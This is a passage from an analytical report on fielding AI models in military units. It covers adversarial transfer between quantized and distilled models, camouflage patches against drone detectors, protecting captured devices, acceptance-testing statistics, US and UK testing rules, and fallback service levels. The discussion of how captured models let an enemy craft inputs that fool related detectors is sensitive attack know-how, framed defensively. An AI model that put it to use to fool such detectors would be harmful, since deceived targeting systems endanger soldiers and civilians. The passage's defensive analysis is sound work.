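*David and Goliath* (2024) reports both effects. It tested altered inputs made for 32-bit networks on 16-bit and 8-bit versions, and success depended heavily on the combination of model and attack method. The paper also compares the models' gradients, which show how small changes to an input affect a model's error. For two of the three tasks, the gradients of the full-precision and quantized versions pointed in unrelated directions, which the paper gives as a reason for weaker transfer. But under one common method, attacks transferred much better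 for one of those two tasks, detecting people in photographs, than for the others, so unrelated gradients do not guarantee safety.

*Breaking TinyML* (2026) provides the closest evidence on models related by distillation. It describes surrogate models built to imitate an 8-bit model running on a device, much as a student model imitates its teacher. Images altered to fool the surrogates also fooled the 8-bit model. For full-precision models, the paper reports equal transfer in one place and a weaker effect in another, but this inconsistency doesn't affect the 8-bit result. If that result holds for larger models, an enemy who captures a device could use its student model to find weaknesses in the teacher at headquarters.

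Rounding the input image may help more than rounding the weights. In *TREND* (2020), when models received very coarsely rounded images, very few images altered to fool one model also fooled another, though some did. But 2 bits per colour allows only four levels of each, and a detector may need finer detail to find a distant vehicle.

These experiments used small classifiers, so they don't measure the transfer rate for a drone's detector or the company's language model. They do show that the 4-bit and 16-bit versions of one model shouldn't count as two independent models after a device is captured.

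An enemy may not need to capture a device to get a similar model. The base model of EdgeRunner 20B, for example, is public, and Bondar reports that Russian developers also adapt public models such as Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek. In such cases, capturing the device mainly gives the enemy the military training, the adapters and whatever else is on the disk.

### Patches seen from the air

The transfer experiments changed the model's input data directly, but on a battlefield the enemy has to change the scene itself, for instance by fixing a printed pattern, called an adversarial patch, to the roof of a vehicle.

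A camera loses much of a patch's pattern at a distance. A 4K video frame is 3,840 pixels wide, so when it covers a strip of ground 200 metres wide, a patch one metre square fills about 370 pixels. If the drone climbs until the frame covers 800 metres, the patch fills about 23. Many detectors also shrink each frame before they process it. Printing changes the patch's colours, and mud, shadow and the viewing angle change its appearance further. A patch that hides a vehicle in one frame may fail in the next, so a detector that combines several frames is harder to fool.

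If a patch works when pasted into an image file, that is only weak evidence that it would work on a real roof. Filming a printed patch from a drone at normal flying height gives much better evidence, though a test range lacks the smoke and dirt of combat.

The defenders of Zaporizhzhia have tried something similar in the field. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that they propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the drones' image recognition. The article doesn't report whether the sheeting worked or connect it with the recovered code. The July drone missed its target because it failed to clear an apartment building, so that attack isn't evidence that the sheeting works either.

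A patch also has to suit the kind of guidance it targets. According to Bondar, the basic guidance on mass-produced Molniyas follows a contrasting, moving object the operator has chosen, without classifying it. A pattern that makes a classifier mistake a tank for a tractor would be irrelevant to that system.

### Stored documents and training data

The files on a captured device may do more immediate harm than its model. The invented company's laptop holds orders, patrol reports, a radio plan and a history of questions. If the supply sergeant asked that morning how far four vehicles could go by a particular detour, that question would reveal the route. The embeddings used for retrieval also need protection, because they can reveal some of the text they were made from.

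The weights leak less information, and what they leak is harder to predict. A model can reproduce passages from its training data, especially those it saw many times. EdgeRunner-Camo was trained on Army staff's conversations, so a captor might try to extract details of them from the model. A small adapter trained on one unit's reports could be riskier than its size suggests, since all its training text concerns that unit. Developers can reduce this risk by removing names, positions and call signs before training, and by keeping current plans in documents that the unit can delete.

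The company can change its radio plan and route within hours, which makes the stolen copies much less useful. But the enemy can keep exploiting a weakness in the model's weights until every unit has a new model.

### Locking the model

Encrypting the model file protects it while the device is off. Tom's Hardware reports that neither the drone from the July attack nor recovered test drones had this protection. But the processor has to decrypt the weights to use them, so someone who captures a running, unlocked laptop may be able to copy them from memory.

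Secure hardware stores the key in a protected chip, which releases it only to approved software. This makes copying the model harder, though a well-equipped laboratory may still defeat the chip, given time. It also doesn't stop a captor from using the approved software to query the model. The surrogates in *Breaking TinyML* needed 50,000 queries, which a device handling 30 images a second could answer in under half an hour. Copying a larger model would probably take more. The laptop should therefore ask for a login after every restart and every few idle minutes.

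Overwriting the 32-byte key takes a fraction of a second, while overwriting the company's model file takes about 11 seconds. But a person or an automatic trigger has to start the erasure. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Military Analyze Russian Drone Equipped with MV Tech* describes a drone that Ukrainian troops captured intact because its operator had forgotten to arm the self-destruct charge. Some of the AI drones that hit Zaporizhzhia also failed to explode, according to Meduza. An automatic trigger, such as a sensor that detects an opened case, doesn't depend on anyone remembering to use it, but it may erase the key when a soldier drops the laptop.

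The crew of a one-way drone can load the key into working memory at launch instead of permanent storage, so the key disappears when the drone loses power. This matters most for drones that headquarters can't contact. Bondar reports that V2U drones intercepted in late 2025 had no modem, which protected them from jamming but would also have prevented anyone from sending an erase command.

### Keys that expire

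A model locked with a short-lived key becomes unusable when the key expires, unless headquarters renews the key. The key on a one-way drone only has to last as long as the flight. A laptop is harder to protect this way because its key can expire while the company using it is cut off from headquarters, which locks out the company as well as any enemy who captures the laptop.

Suppose the company's records show 50 breaks in contact. Of these, 44 lasted less than a day, five lasted one to three days, and one lasted five days.

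| Key lasts | Times the company would have lost its model | Longest use by a captor who has the login |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 6 | 1 day |
| 3 days | 1 | 3 days |
| 7 days | 0 | 7 days |

The lockouts would come during the longest breaks in connection, when the company most needs a local model. A seven-day key for the model and a one-day key for current orders might be a reasonable compromise if the company carries the orders it needs on paper. A commander could also keep a sealed code, separate from the laptop, that extends the model's key once.

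Headquarters can broadcast renewals to a unit that is keeping radio silence. It should encrypt each renewal for a single device so that it can leave out a captured one. The device also needs a protected clock, or the captor could set the date back. An expiry date doesn't help once the enemy has copied the decrypted weights.

### Different models across a force

If all 200 devices in a brigade run the same detector, one capture exposes them all. Four equally common detectors would reduce direct exposure to 50, but some attacks would transfer. If there are *k* models and a share *t* of the remaining devices is vulnerable through transfer, then

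share exposed = 1/*k* + *t*(1 − 1/*k*).

With four models and *t* at 40%, the share is 55%, or 110 devices. If *t* were 90%, the share would be 92.5%, and the extra models would help very little. The brigade can estimate *t* by taking inputs that defeat one of its detectors and trying them on the others. Detectors with different designs and training data should have a lower *t* than four versions of one model.

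Repeated losses weaken this protection. If the enemy recovers ten drones, each equally likely to carry any of the four detectors, it has about a 78% chance of getting all four. A Ukrainian expert estimated in May 2025 that Russia was using 30 to 50 V2Us a day, according to Long War Journal. At that rate, the other side would soon have every version even if it recovered only a small share of the drones intact.

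Variety also requires more money and test time. Each detector needs its own trials in snow, smoke and darkness, and four poorly tested detectors may miss more vehicles than a single good one would after a device carrying it was captured. Two well-tested detectors, with a third held in reserve, are probably a better goal for most forces.

Adversarial training can make each model harder to fool by adding altered inputs, with the correct labels, to its training data. It works best against the kinds of alteration included in training and often lowers accuracy on ordinary images. An enemy who has the retrained model's weights can still search for remaining weaknesses, so the training delays attacks but the model still needs to be replaced.

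### After a loss

The response should begin before anyone knows whether the enemy has opened the device.

1. **Report.** The unit gives the device's number, the time and place, whether it was running and unlocked, and which documents it held.
2. **Revoke.** Headquarters cancels the device's keys and logins, stops its renewals, and rejects any updates signed with its key.
3. **Assess.** Staff look up which other devices carry the same weights, a quantized version, or a model distilled from the same teacher.
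4. **Warn.** Users learn what the model may now get wrong and how to work until they receive a new one.
5. **Replace.** Units receive a tested model that doesn't share the exposed weaknesses, as well as new radio plans and other documents.

The third step depends on records kept from the start. Suppose the lost drone carried an 8-bit detector. If 140 of the brigade's 200 devices use that file and another 40 use the 16-bit original, headquarters should warn the users of all 180. A search for the lost file's checksum would find only the 140, because the two versions have different checksums.

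A warning has to change what people do, so it should include specific instructions. A drone crew told only that "the detector may be compromised" would have to guess how to respond. A better warning would be "Don't treat an area as clear because the detector found nothing; watch the video," though following it takes more of the crew's time.

The table shows how long the warning and a new 50 MB detector would take to arrive in a hypothetical case. Headquarters has a tested replacement ready at 08:00, and the radio link is as fast as the company's.

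| Unit | Warning arrives after | New detector arrives after |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous link | Seconds | About 2 hours |
| Link from 18:00 to 21:00 | 10 hours | About 12 hours |
| Radio silence, with a broadcast at noon | 4 hours | About 6 hours, if every piece arrives |
| No link, supply vehicle due in six days | 6 days | 6 days |

Supply vehicles would always have to carry a new language model. If headquarters needs three weeks to train and test a replacement, that delay matters far more than the radio.

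Units can replace the model faster after a device is captured if every device carries an encrypted reserve model from the start. Headquarters then only has to send a key, encrypted separately for each remaining device, and the reserve becomes available almost as soon as the warning arrives. The captured device also holds the reserve file but never receives the key. Developers should train the reserve differently from the main model, or the same adversarial inputs may work on both.

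Neither method reaches the unit with no link, which will keep trusting the exposed detector for six days. A neighbouring unit could pass on a signed warning if the two meet. Otherwise, the crew needs a standing order before it leaves. For example, after three days without contact, the crew could be required to assume that the enemy has a copy of the detector and to stop treating the lack of an alert as a sign that a road is clear.

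## Testing the fielded build before acceptance

Before a brigade accepts its first language model or a replacement for a captured detector, it should test the fielded build, meaning the exact combination of model file, number format, software and hardware that a unit receives. Results for the original model on a developer's server are weaker evidence, because every step in moving the model from that server to the unit's laptop can change its answers.

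Quantization can change several per cent of a model's answers even when its average score stays the same, and other parts of the build can change answers too. Suppose a developer tests a model on a server that accepts 32,000 tokens at once, but the laptop's software accepts only 8,000 to save memory. The invented company's 30 patrol reports come to 18,000 tokens, so the laptop drops more than half of the text, even though the same model file passed its tests on the server. Different processors may also add up long lists of numbers in different orders, and the small differences in rounding can change a few answers.

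FitzGerald and colleagues tested EdgeRunner 20B in a form fairly close to a fielded build, because they report results for the quantized model. But they asked the military questions without standing instructions, although elsewhere they assume that a user's request comes with about 1,000 tokens of such instructions. A unit that receives the model with those instructions and a document search has a different build from the one they tested.

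### Choosing among 36 builds

Three model sizes, three precisions and four types of hardware make 36 builds, and one optional adapter would make 72. Running the questions takes fairly little work. At 10 tokens per second, each build's 1,200 answers take two hours if they are 60 tokens long and about three and a half days if they are 2,625 tokens long. Marking takes more work, since 36 builds would produce 43,200 answers, or 360 hours of marking at 30 seconds each. Field trials take even more, so the brigade should save them for the builds that matter most. The table shows one invented plan.

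| Builds | Number | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Too big for the hardware, or wanted by no unit | 12 | None, and no unit may use them |
| The most widely issued build of each model size | 3 | Full |
| The lowest precision of each size, on the weakest hardware | 3 | Full |
| The rest | 18 | Comparison |

In a comparison test, staff give a build the same questions as a fully tested build of the same size and mark only the answers that differ from ones they have already marked. Each type of hardware also needs a long run in the heat and on battery, because the questions alone wouldn't test those conditions.

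A build should get the full test if it does worse in the comparison than the brigade allows, or if it changes many more answers than related builds do. Any build that will nominate targets should get the full test whatever its comparison results. If the brigade picks the best scorer among 18 builds, some of that build's lead is probably luck, so the brigade should retest it on new questions.

### What the full test includes

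Testers should write down the requirements for each task before seeing any results, and make them stricter where an unnoticed error would do more harm. For the maintenance task, for example, the build might have to find the right page 95% of the time and show a figure from the wrong truck less than 1% of the time.

The test questions should come from people who do the work, and the developer shouldn't see them. FitzGerald and colleagues call sets that experts write from scratch without AI help "gold", and say that these cost far more than sets that experts only check. The extra cost is easiest to justify for tasks where errors are dangerous. Even hidden questions become less useful once the developer learns which answers failed and can train the next version to fix them, so testers need a reserve of unused questions.

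The build and its parent, the original 16-bit model, then answer the same questions with the same settings. This comparison shows how much the shrinking hurt performance, but both models could still be too weak for the job, so the build also has to meet the written requirements. Testers should report results separately for each condition, such as snow or garbled transcripts. If they spread 1,200 questions evenly over six conditions, each condition gets 200, which gives a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way at 80% accuracy.

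Testers should disconnect the laptop, restart it, and use it offline for as long as the longest loss of connection the unit expects. Switching off the radio for an hour isn't enough, because software that has already logged in may run normally until its licence check fails on the third day. Testers should also cut the link halfway through an answer, then reconnect and check which documents the laptop has kept.

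Trials with users measure what people do with the answers. In a hypothetical trial, 20 mechanics each look up ten torque figures in a paper manual and ten others on the laptop, and half of them start with the laptop. The testers plant a few wrong answers and count how many the mechanics use to tighten a wheel nut. They also compare the speed of the two methods, since a laptop that is as accurate as paper but slower may not be worth carrying. The trial has 400 look-ups but only 20 mechanics, so one careless person can distort the result.

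The test should end with a written limit on use, which a soldier can follow more easily than an accuracy score. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written for US defence, recommends tying evidence to explicit claims about a system and maintaining that assurance after fielding. For the company, such a claim might read: "Build 14 finds maintenance pages for three listed trucks, in English, at up to 45 °C. Open the page before using any figure. This build is not approved for drug doses."

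### How many questions are enough

In a paired comparison, only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong can reveal a difference. If *f* is the share of such questions and *d* is the fall in accuracy that the testers want to detect, the number of questions they need is about

*n* = 7.85 × *f* / *d*²

The 7.85 comes from two common choices, a 5% significance level and 80% power. The test then finds a difference 5% of the time when there is none, and detects a real fall of size *d* 80% of the time. Suppose 4% of answers change from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, so that 6% change in total and accuracy falls by 2 points. The formula gives 7.85 × 0.06 / 0.02², or about 1,200 questions.

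Detecting a fall of 1 point would take four times as many questions as detecting a fall of 2 points. Giving both models the same questions greatly reduces the number needed. If they answered different questions, detecting a fall from 80% to 78% would take about 6,500 questions for each model.

The next table shows the smallest drop that tests of various sizes would detect 80% of the time, again assuming that 6% of answers change. All the sizes except 1,200 come from EdgeRunner AI's military test sets.

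| Questions | Smallest fall detected |
|---|---|
| 142 (cyber) | 5.7 points |
| 180 (combat arms) | 5.1 points |
| 446 (combat medic) | 3.2 points |
| 1,200 | 2.0 points |
| 5,000 (general military) | 1.0 point |

On the cyber set, the test could reliably detect the damage only if nearly all the changed answers changed for the worse. The specialist sets are therefore too small to check a compressed build for a 2-point drop.

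FitzGerald and colleagues ran the cyber and combat-arms questions three times and the medic questions twice, with a different random seed each time. Three runs of 142 questions produce 426 answers, but a model that doesn't know a fact will usually fail the same question every time. If *r* is the number of runs and *ρ* is the correlation between a model's results on the same question, the runs are worth

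*nr* / (1 + (*r* − 1)*ρ*)

independent questions. With a correlation of 0.8 (an invented figure), the three runs are worth about 164 questions. Even an unlimited number of runs would be worth only about 178.

Rare, serious failures need a different calculation. A build that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of completing 300 independent trials without a failure. So 300 trials without a failure rule out a failure rate above about 1% with 95% confidence, but the rate could still be close to 1%. At that rate, 200 devices each answering ten questions a day would produce about 20 failures a day.

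| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A single failure among 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%. The trials also have to resemble the unit's work.

### Showing that a build is no worse

A tie on an ordinary significance test, like EdgeRunner 20B's seven with GPT-5, doesn't show that a build is as good. A non-inferiority test puts the burden on the new build, which passes only if the data rule out a fall larger than a margin the testers chose in advance. If *b* answers went from right to wrong and *c* went from wrong to right, the largest plausible fall is about

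(*b* − *c*)/*n* + 1.645 × √(*b* + *c*)/*n*

The 1.645 gives 95% confidence that the true fall is no larger. The invented results below use a margin of 2 points.

| Questions | Got worse | Got better | Measured fall | Ordinary test | Largest plausible fall | Non-inferiority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 142 | 5 | 3 | 1.4 points | No significant difference | 4.7 points | Fails |
| 1,200 | 42 | 30 | 1.0 point | No significant difference | 2.2 points | Fails |
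| 5,000 | 175 | 125 | 1.0 point | Significantly worse | 1.6 points | Passes |

The build in the last row is clearly a little worse than its parent, but the brigade had decided in advance that it could accept a drop of that size. The build tested on 142 questions might be just as good, but the test was too small to show it. A build exactly as accurate as its parent would pass a 142-question test only about a quarter of the time, compared with nearly nine times in ten for a 1,200-question test.

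The allowed drop in score from the original to a new build should depend on the consequences of errors. A 2-point drop may be acceptable for sorting captured notes but far too large for spotting mines. Testers also have to compare every new build with the same original. If they compare each update only with the last one and allow a 2-point drop each time, five updates could lose 10 points even though each one passes.

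The fielded build can also be compared with the older technology or human decisions it replaces. In such cases, a project may be able to argue that the risk is no greater than before, according to the British Ministry of Defence's policy JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). For the supply sergeant's fuel estimates, that would mean testing the laptop's figures against ones worked out by hand from a consumption table.

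### American and British rules

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024. It covers operational testing, which checks whether a system works for its users in realistic conditions. The manual applies to a drone's vehicle detector, but it excludes generative AI, including language models, until test procedures for it mature. The department's broader *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) covers operational testing of its systems in general. A language model bought through the department's acquisition system would therefore presumably need some operational testing, but without the manual's AI procedures. It is less clear what applies to a free assistant that soldiers download themselves.

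JSP 936 applies to all British defence projects that include AI. Its cover note calls it an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools are still in development. The note tells teams that can't comply yet to understand the risk and plan how they will comply. The ministry promises to review the policy at least every two years, so a review is due around November 2026.

| Subject | US manual | JSP 936 |
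|---|---|---|
| Language models | Excluded for now | Included |
| Sealed questions | Testers must withhold an independent set from developers | A separate team must have its own verification data |
| Compression or new hardware | Testers must consider the effects | Teams must analyse differences, and test again after substantial changes |
| Users | Tests must cover whether users notice and react to unexpected behaviour | Users must take part in testing, including after updates |
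| After fielding | A monitoring plan, criteria for new tests, and support for returning to an earlier version | Monitoring, and tests of old and new behaviour after an update |
| Pass mark | Each programme sets its own | Each project sets its own |

Both documents support testing the fielded build, and the US manual also requires tests against evasion and data poisoning. But neither specifies how many questions a test should include. A team could follow the procedures with 142 questions and still miss a large fall in accuracy.

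The manual cites American defence authorisation acts, the yearly laws that set defence policy, mainly as the source of officials' powers. For example, it cites the act for fiscal year 2019 as the basis for the Chief Digital and AI Officer's role in assuring AI systems. In its report on the 2026 act, the Senate committee asked for an audit of the office that wrote the manual.

### A smaller test office and faster deployment

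That office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, has shrunk sharply since it issued the manual. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to drop functions that the law doesn't require. Its authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026, according to totals from *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives the starting number as 126, so the exact size of the cut is uncertain.

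The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Part of the drop came from programmes that had finished testing, merged or ended, rather than from the cuts. According to Military Times, in February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track route called the middle tier of acquisition. The office also lost its directorate for emerging technologies, which is unlikely to help with writing the missing procedures for language models.

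Hegseth argued that the office had redundant functions that slowed the delivery of good weapons, and that the cuts would save $300 million a year. GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes. But the remaining staff told the auditors that they had too many programmes, some outside their expertise, and that troops were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. These staff have an interest in a larger office, and GAO didn't identify a faulty weapon that got through because of the cuts. Still, their complaint is specific, and a smaller office would also be worse at finding such a weapon. In a June 2025 letter publicised by her office (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren went further and said the cuts would cost service members' lives.

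The test office has taken its reports offline, although the law requires it to publish its annual ones, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Staff with a department access card can still read the collection. An official said adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American weaknesses from the reports, while critics see an attempt to avoid scrutiny. The security concern is reasonable for new reports, but much weaker for ones that anyone could have copied years ago. The department also has few staff overseeing responsible AI. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office in charge had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026.

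Meanwhile, the pressure to deploy has grown. In January 2026, Hegseth signed a strategy for the Pentagon, which now uses the name Department of War. The strategy (Department of War, 2026) calls for deploying the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. It lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers", and creates a board that can waive requirements not set by law. It says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that models don't behave quite as intended.

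The case for speed is strongest where the enemy adapts quickly. If drones and defences change every few weeks, a detector that spends six months in testing may be worse by the time it arrives than an untested new one. Soldiers also face risks while they wait, and field use will reveal problems that no test range would. The strategy therefore calls for feedback within days and rapid updates.

Fielding a model first and correcting it later depends on a connection, so the argument for doing so is much weaker for local models than for the Pentagon's cloud services.

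A 30-day limit still leaves time for useful tests. If practitioners have already written the questions, comparing 1,200 answers takes hours or days, and a trial with 20 mechanics might take a week. Writing good questions and finding staff to run the trials take longer, so cutting the test staff makes it harder to deploy models both quickly and safely. Testing for a new theatre or a task with deadly consequences may take more than 30 days, and the unit could keep using its old build in the meantime.

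### When to test again

An accepted build stays accepted only as long as its parts and its surroundings stay the same. JSP 936 names new processors and operating systems as possible reasons to demonstrate performance again, and the American manual tells programme managers to set their own triggers. The company could use these:

| Change | Minimum retest |
|---|---|
| New weights, including fine-tuning in the field | Full test |
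| New adapter | Full test on its own tasks, comparison on the others |
| New runtime (the software that runs the model) or driver | Known-answer questions, then a comparison if any output differs |
| New chip or device | Comparison, plus runs in heat and on battery |
| New theatre | New questions and images from there, and a new trial with users |
| New standing instructions or search software | Comparison, with questions that need the stored documents |

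A small software update can be as harmful as a new model. It might, for example, change how the software marks where the instructions end and the user's question begins, so that the model treats part of the question as an instruction. The known-answer questions would probably reveal this within minutes, and the company can run them without a network link.

The effect of a new theatre on the detector is easy to overlook because nothing on the laptop has changed. If a brigade moves from farmland to jungle, the known-answer questions give the same outputs as before. A paired comparison with the parent model may also show no drop in accuracy, because both models fail on the same unfamiliar vehicles. Only labelled examples from the jungle can show whether the detector still meets its requirement. Until the brigade has them, the written limit on the detector's use should exclude the jungle.

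## Designing what happens when the model or the link fails

A brigade that bans the use of its detector in the jungle still has to find vehicles there, even if crews have to watch the video themselves. This is a fallback, a simpler way of doing a task when the model or the link fails. A unit has to choose its fallbacks in advance because most need stored manuals, printed tables or practice.

### Five service levels

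The table gives an invented plan for the infantry company's laptop.

| Service level | Trigger | What the user sees | Tasks withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Five minutes of steady connection | "Connected" and the model's name | None of the approved tasks |
| Local model, with later review | No reply for 10 seconds, or an order for radio silence | An amber bar on every answer, and the time of the last update | Long plans, and translations that someone will act on unread |
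| Smaller model | Battery at 30%, or overheating | "Reduced model" on every answer | Summaries and open questions; it still sorts reports and fills in forms |
| Document search | Battery at 20%, a failed self-test, or an order to stop using the model | A list of pages, with no written answer | Everything that needs generated text |
| Paper procedure | No working laptop | Printed cards and tables | Everything the cards don't cover |

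Tasks that the company never gives to a model, such as recalling drug doses, stay off the list even with a perfect link.

The company requires the link to stay connected for longer before moving up a level than it must be silent before moving down. Otherwise an intermittent link would cause the model to change every few minutes. The software should also tell the user before it moves a conversation to another model, because a long exchange with a frontier model may not fit in the laptop's memory.

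Armed forces already plan communications in a similar way. A PACE plan lists primary, alternate, contingency and emergency methods, such as a data radio, a satellite phone, a long-range voice radio and a messenger. If two posts lose the data radio, both switch to the satellite phone without discussing it. In the company's plan, the frontier model is the primary method, the local model is the alternate, the smaller model and document search are contingencies, and paper is the emergency method. A message means the same thing whether it goes by radio or messenger, but a smaller model may give a worse answer, so the company has to decide which tasks stop at each level as well as what replaces the model.

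A good PACE plan also avoids methods that fail together. Four of the company's five levels run on one laptop, so a cracked screen would leave the company with only paper. Keeping a copy of the manuals on a phone would help, and plain text takes up little space.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

Aircraft engineers have a well-developed method for switching to a fallback, called the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller does most of the flying because it performs better, although nobody can prove that it is always safe. A simple controller, which engineers have verified, stands by. A monitor watches the aircraft and switches to the simple controller while that controller can still recover the aircraft.

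Suppose a neural network flies a drone that must stay above a minimum height. If the drone descends at speed *v*, the switch takes *t* seconds and the simple controller can slow the descent at a rate *a*, the monitor has to act when the drone is still at least this far above the minimum:

*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

At a descent speed of 10 metres per second, with a half-second delay and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 15 metres, with 5 metres covered during the delay and 10 while braking. At 20 metres per second it is 50 metres. The monitor needs only the height and the speed of descent, so engineers can test it thoroughly however complicated the neural network is.

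ASTM International's standard F3269 covers this approach under the name run-time assurance. The standard is meant for aircraft with functions too complex to verify by the usual methods.

Run-time assurance suits flight control because a few measurements show that danger is near, and a verified controller can deal with it. It can also work for other software whose output is easy to check. Sha's example was a fast, unverified sorting program backed by a slow, verified one, where a simple check shows whether the list is in order.

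Most sentences have no such check. "The north bridge is open" and "the north bridge is closed" are equally fluent, so a monitor would need current information about the bridge to catch the false one, and software with that information could answer the question without a language model. A second language model could judge any sentence, but it would be as hard to verify as the first. Fixed rules can still reject an impossible grid reference or fuel figure. For everything else, the company has a simple fallback, such as the printed card, but no equally simple way to detect when to use it.

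A drone's target detector has the same problem. A monitor can end the flight after 20 minutes, or turn the drone back at a boundary if jamming hasn't corrupted its position data, but it can't distinguish a tank from a tractor.

### One thousand questions, with and without a link

Without a reliable monitor, the company has to depend on the local model to flag its own doubtful answers. Suppose the model answers 1,000 questions, gets 150 wrong, and flags 90 of those errors along with 85 right answers. When the link works, the laptop sends the 175 flagged questions to a larger model that is 95% accurate, which gets about 9 of them wrong.

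| Of 1,000 questions (invented figures) | Link: larger model takes flagged questions | No link: flagged answers withheld | No link: flagged answers used anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 931 | 765 | 850 |
| Wrong and unnoticed | 69 | 60 | 150 |
| No answer | 0 | 175 | 0 |

Losing the link reduces the number of unnoticed errors from 69 to 60, but only because the company gets fewer answers. The error rate among those answers rises slightly, from 6.9% to 7.3%. The main loss is the 175 unanswered questions. Staff under pressure may use the flagged answers anyway, but only 49% of those are right.

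The larger model doesn't help with the 60 unflagged errors, because the laptop never sends it those questions. It may also do worse than 95% on the flagged questions, which are probably harder than average. If it gets 80% of them right, it makes 35 errors and the total rises to 95 errors.

The software company Primer sells a system that divides work this way. Primer's *AI robustness for denied, degraded, intermittent, or limited (DDIL) environments* (2025) describes a test in which a model with 335 million parameters sorted politicians' tweets by sentiment and passed the ones it was unsure about to GPT-4. GPT-4 alone did better than the small model alone. But when the small model kept 65% of the tweets, the combination halved the delay and scored about 5% higher than GPT-4 alone on F1, a measure that takes both false alarms and misses into account. So a larger model isn't necessarily better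 at every question than a small one trained for a single narrow task.

The test is weaker evidence about a disconnected unit, because Primer's small model learns from the larger model's answers and retrains periodically as the data change. Both require a link. The test also used a public dataset with artificially balanced classes. Primer's broader point, that most software built on large models stops completely when the cloud is out of reach, is a good argument for having more than one service level.

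### Centurion III and other systems that switch

Legion Intelligence, an American company, launched a small computer called Centurion III in May 2026. According to ExecutiveBiz (2026), it can switch automatically from frontier models in the cloud to models on the device when the network is unavailable, and it keeps its audit log running. Both this article and Military Embedded Systems' *Legion Intelligence unveils agentic AI platform and laptop-class edge system* (2026) rely on the company's account, and ExecutiveBiz promotes a conference that Legion sponsors.

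Legion says it demonstrated the platform at two military exercises, Scarlet Dragon 26-01 and SOCOM TE 26-2. The first probably did not test the switch from a cloud model. *Legion Intelligence at the Edge*, a page by the reseller Carahsoft, describes the system at Scarlet Dragon as standalone and fully disconnected, so it had no cloud model to switch from. The page also calls the product Centurion, without the "III", so it may have been an earlier version.

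At SOCOM TE 26-2, Legion combined its software with another company's deployment platform and Hewlett Packard Enterprise hardware to show that work could continue offline. That may have been a better test of the switch to offline work, but ExecutiveBiz doesn't report how long the switch took, whether any work was lost or how much worse the answers became. Centurion III uses Intel's AI PC technology, so its hardware may also differ from what Legion used at the event.

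The results published from Scarlet Dragon are about speed and ease of use. Carahsoft claims that Centurion cut the time to produce intelligence from hours to minutes. Its *Legion Command Vessel Experience at SOF Week 2026* adds that the system went from installation to use in one day and that most users were proficient within an hour. The claims are plausible, but they come from a company that sells the product and include no error rate. Even users who can operate the system after an hour have hardly had enough time to learn when the model is likely to be wrong.

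A better exercise would cut the link without warning during a task. Observers could then measure how much work was lost, compare the answers from before and after the cut, and ask users which model they thought had produced each one.

### Silent switching

Some designers deliberately hide the switch to local processing from users. *Edge-Enabled Multimodal Clinical Workflows Under DIL Operational Constraints* (Killcommons) presents a military medical system that processes scans and drafts radiology reports on local hardware when the network fails. The interface hides the state of the network, so clinicians work the same way with or without a connection.

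It makes sense to keep the buttons and menus the same, because a busy surgeon shouldn't have to manage a network. But the surgeon needs to know if a less capable model has drafted the report. Killcommons, who runs the company behind the system, says that it kept working throughout trials without a reliable link and that final measurements will come later. The planned measurements cover speed, availability, recovery after reconnection and the burden on staff, but not whether the reports are correct.

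Staff can miss many more errors if they trust a weaker backup model as much as the better one it replaced. Suppose the company's staff are used to a frontier model that gets 5% of questions wrong, and they check one answer in ten. Of 1,000 answers, 50 are wrong, and the staff miss about 45 of them. If the laptop switches to a local model with a 15% error rate without any notice, and the staff keep checking one in ten, they miss about 135. They would have to check 70% of the answers to get back to 45 missed errors.

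The label should be on every answer, because the officer who reads the answer may have been asleep when the notice of the switch appeared. It should also stay there when someone copies the text into an order. Even a clear label helps only if people know what it means for their work. *Local AI & Disconnected Ops*, a training text for analysts, warns that someone who has used only cloud models isn't ready for all the conditions in which a local one is needed. The company can prepare its staff by having them use each service level in barracks and showing them which answers were wrong.

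Paper procedures need practice too. If the supply sergeant has let the laptop estimate fuel for six months, he may be slow with the consumption table or forget to allow for a detour. A monthly exercise without the laptop would show how long he takes and how many mistakes he makes. If he has become much worse, the company can't rely on the paper procedure and effectively has four service levels instead of five.

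### Reviewing answers when the link returns

In the example with 1,000 questions, the company should send all of them to the larger model on reconnection, not just the 175 that went unanswered. The answers to the rest include 60 errors that the staff didn't notice and may have acted on. At 3,000 characters each, the 1,000 questions take about six minutes to send over the company's radio, plus the time for the replies.

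If the larger model is 95% accurate on the 825 unflagged questions and its errors are independent of the local model's, it will correct 57 of the local model's 60 mistakes. It will also get about 38 questions wrong that the local model got right. An officer will then have about 95 disagreements to settle, which will take about eight hours at five minutes each. If the two models share errors, the review will find fewer than 57 mistakes.

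The officer should start with decisions that the company can still change. To sort the queue, the laptop has to record which model gave each answer, which documents the model used, and whether anyone acted on the answer or sent it to another unit. A correction then has to reach everyone who received the original answer.

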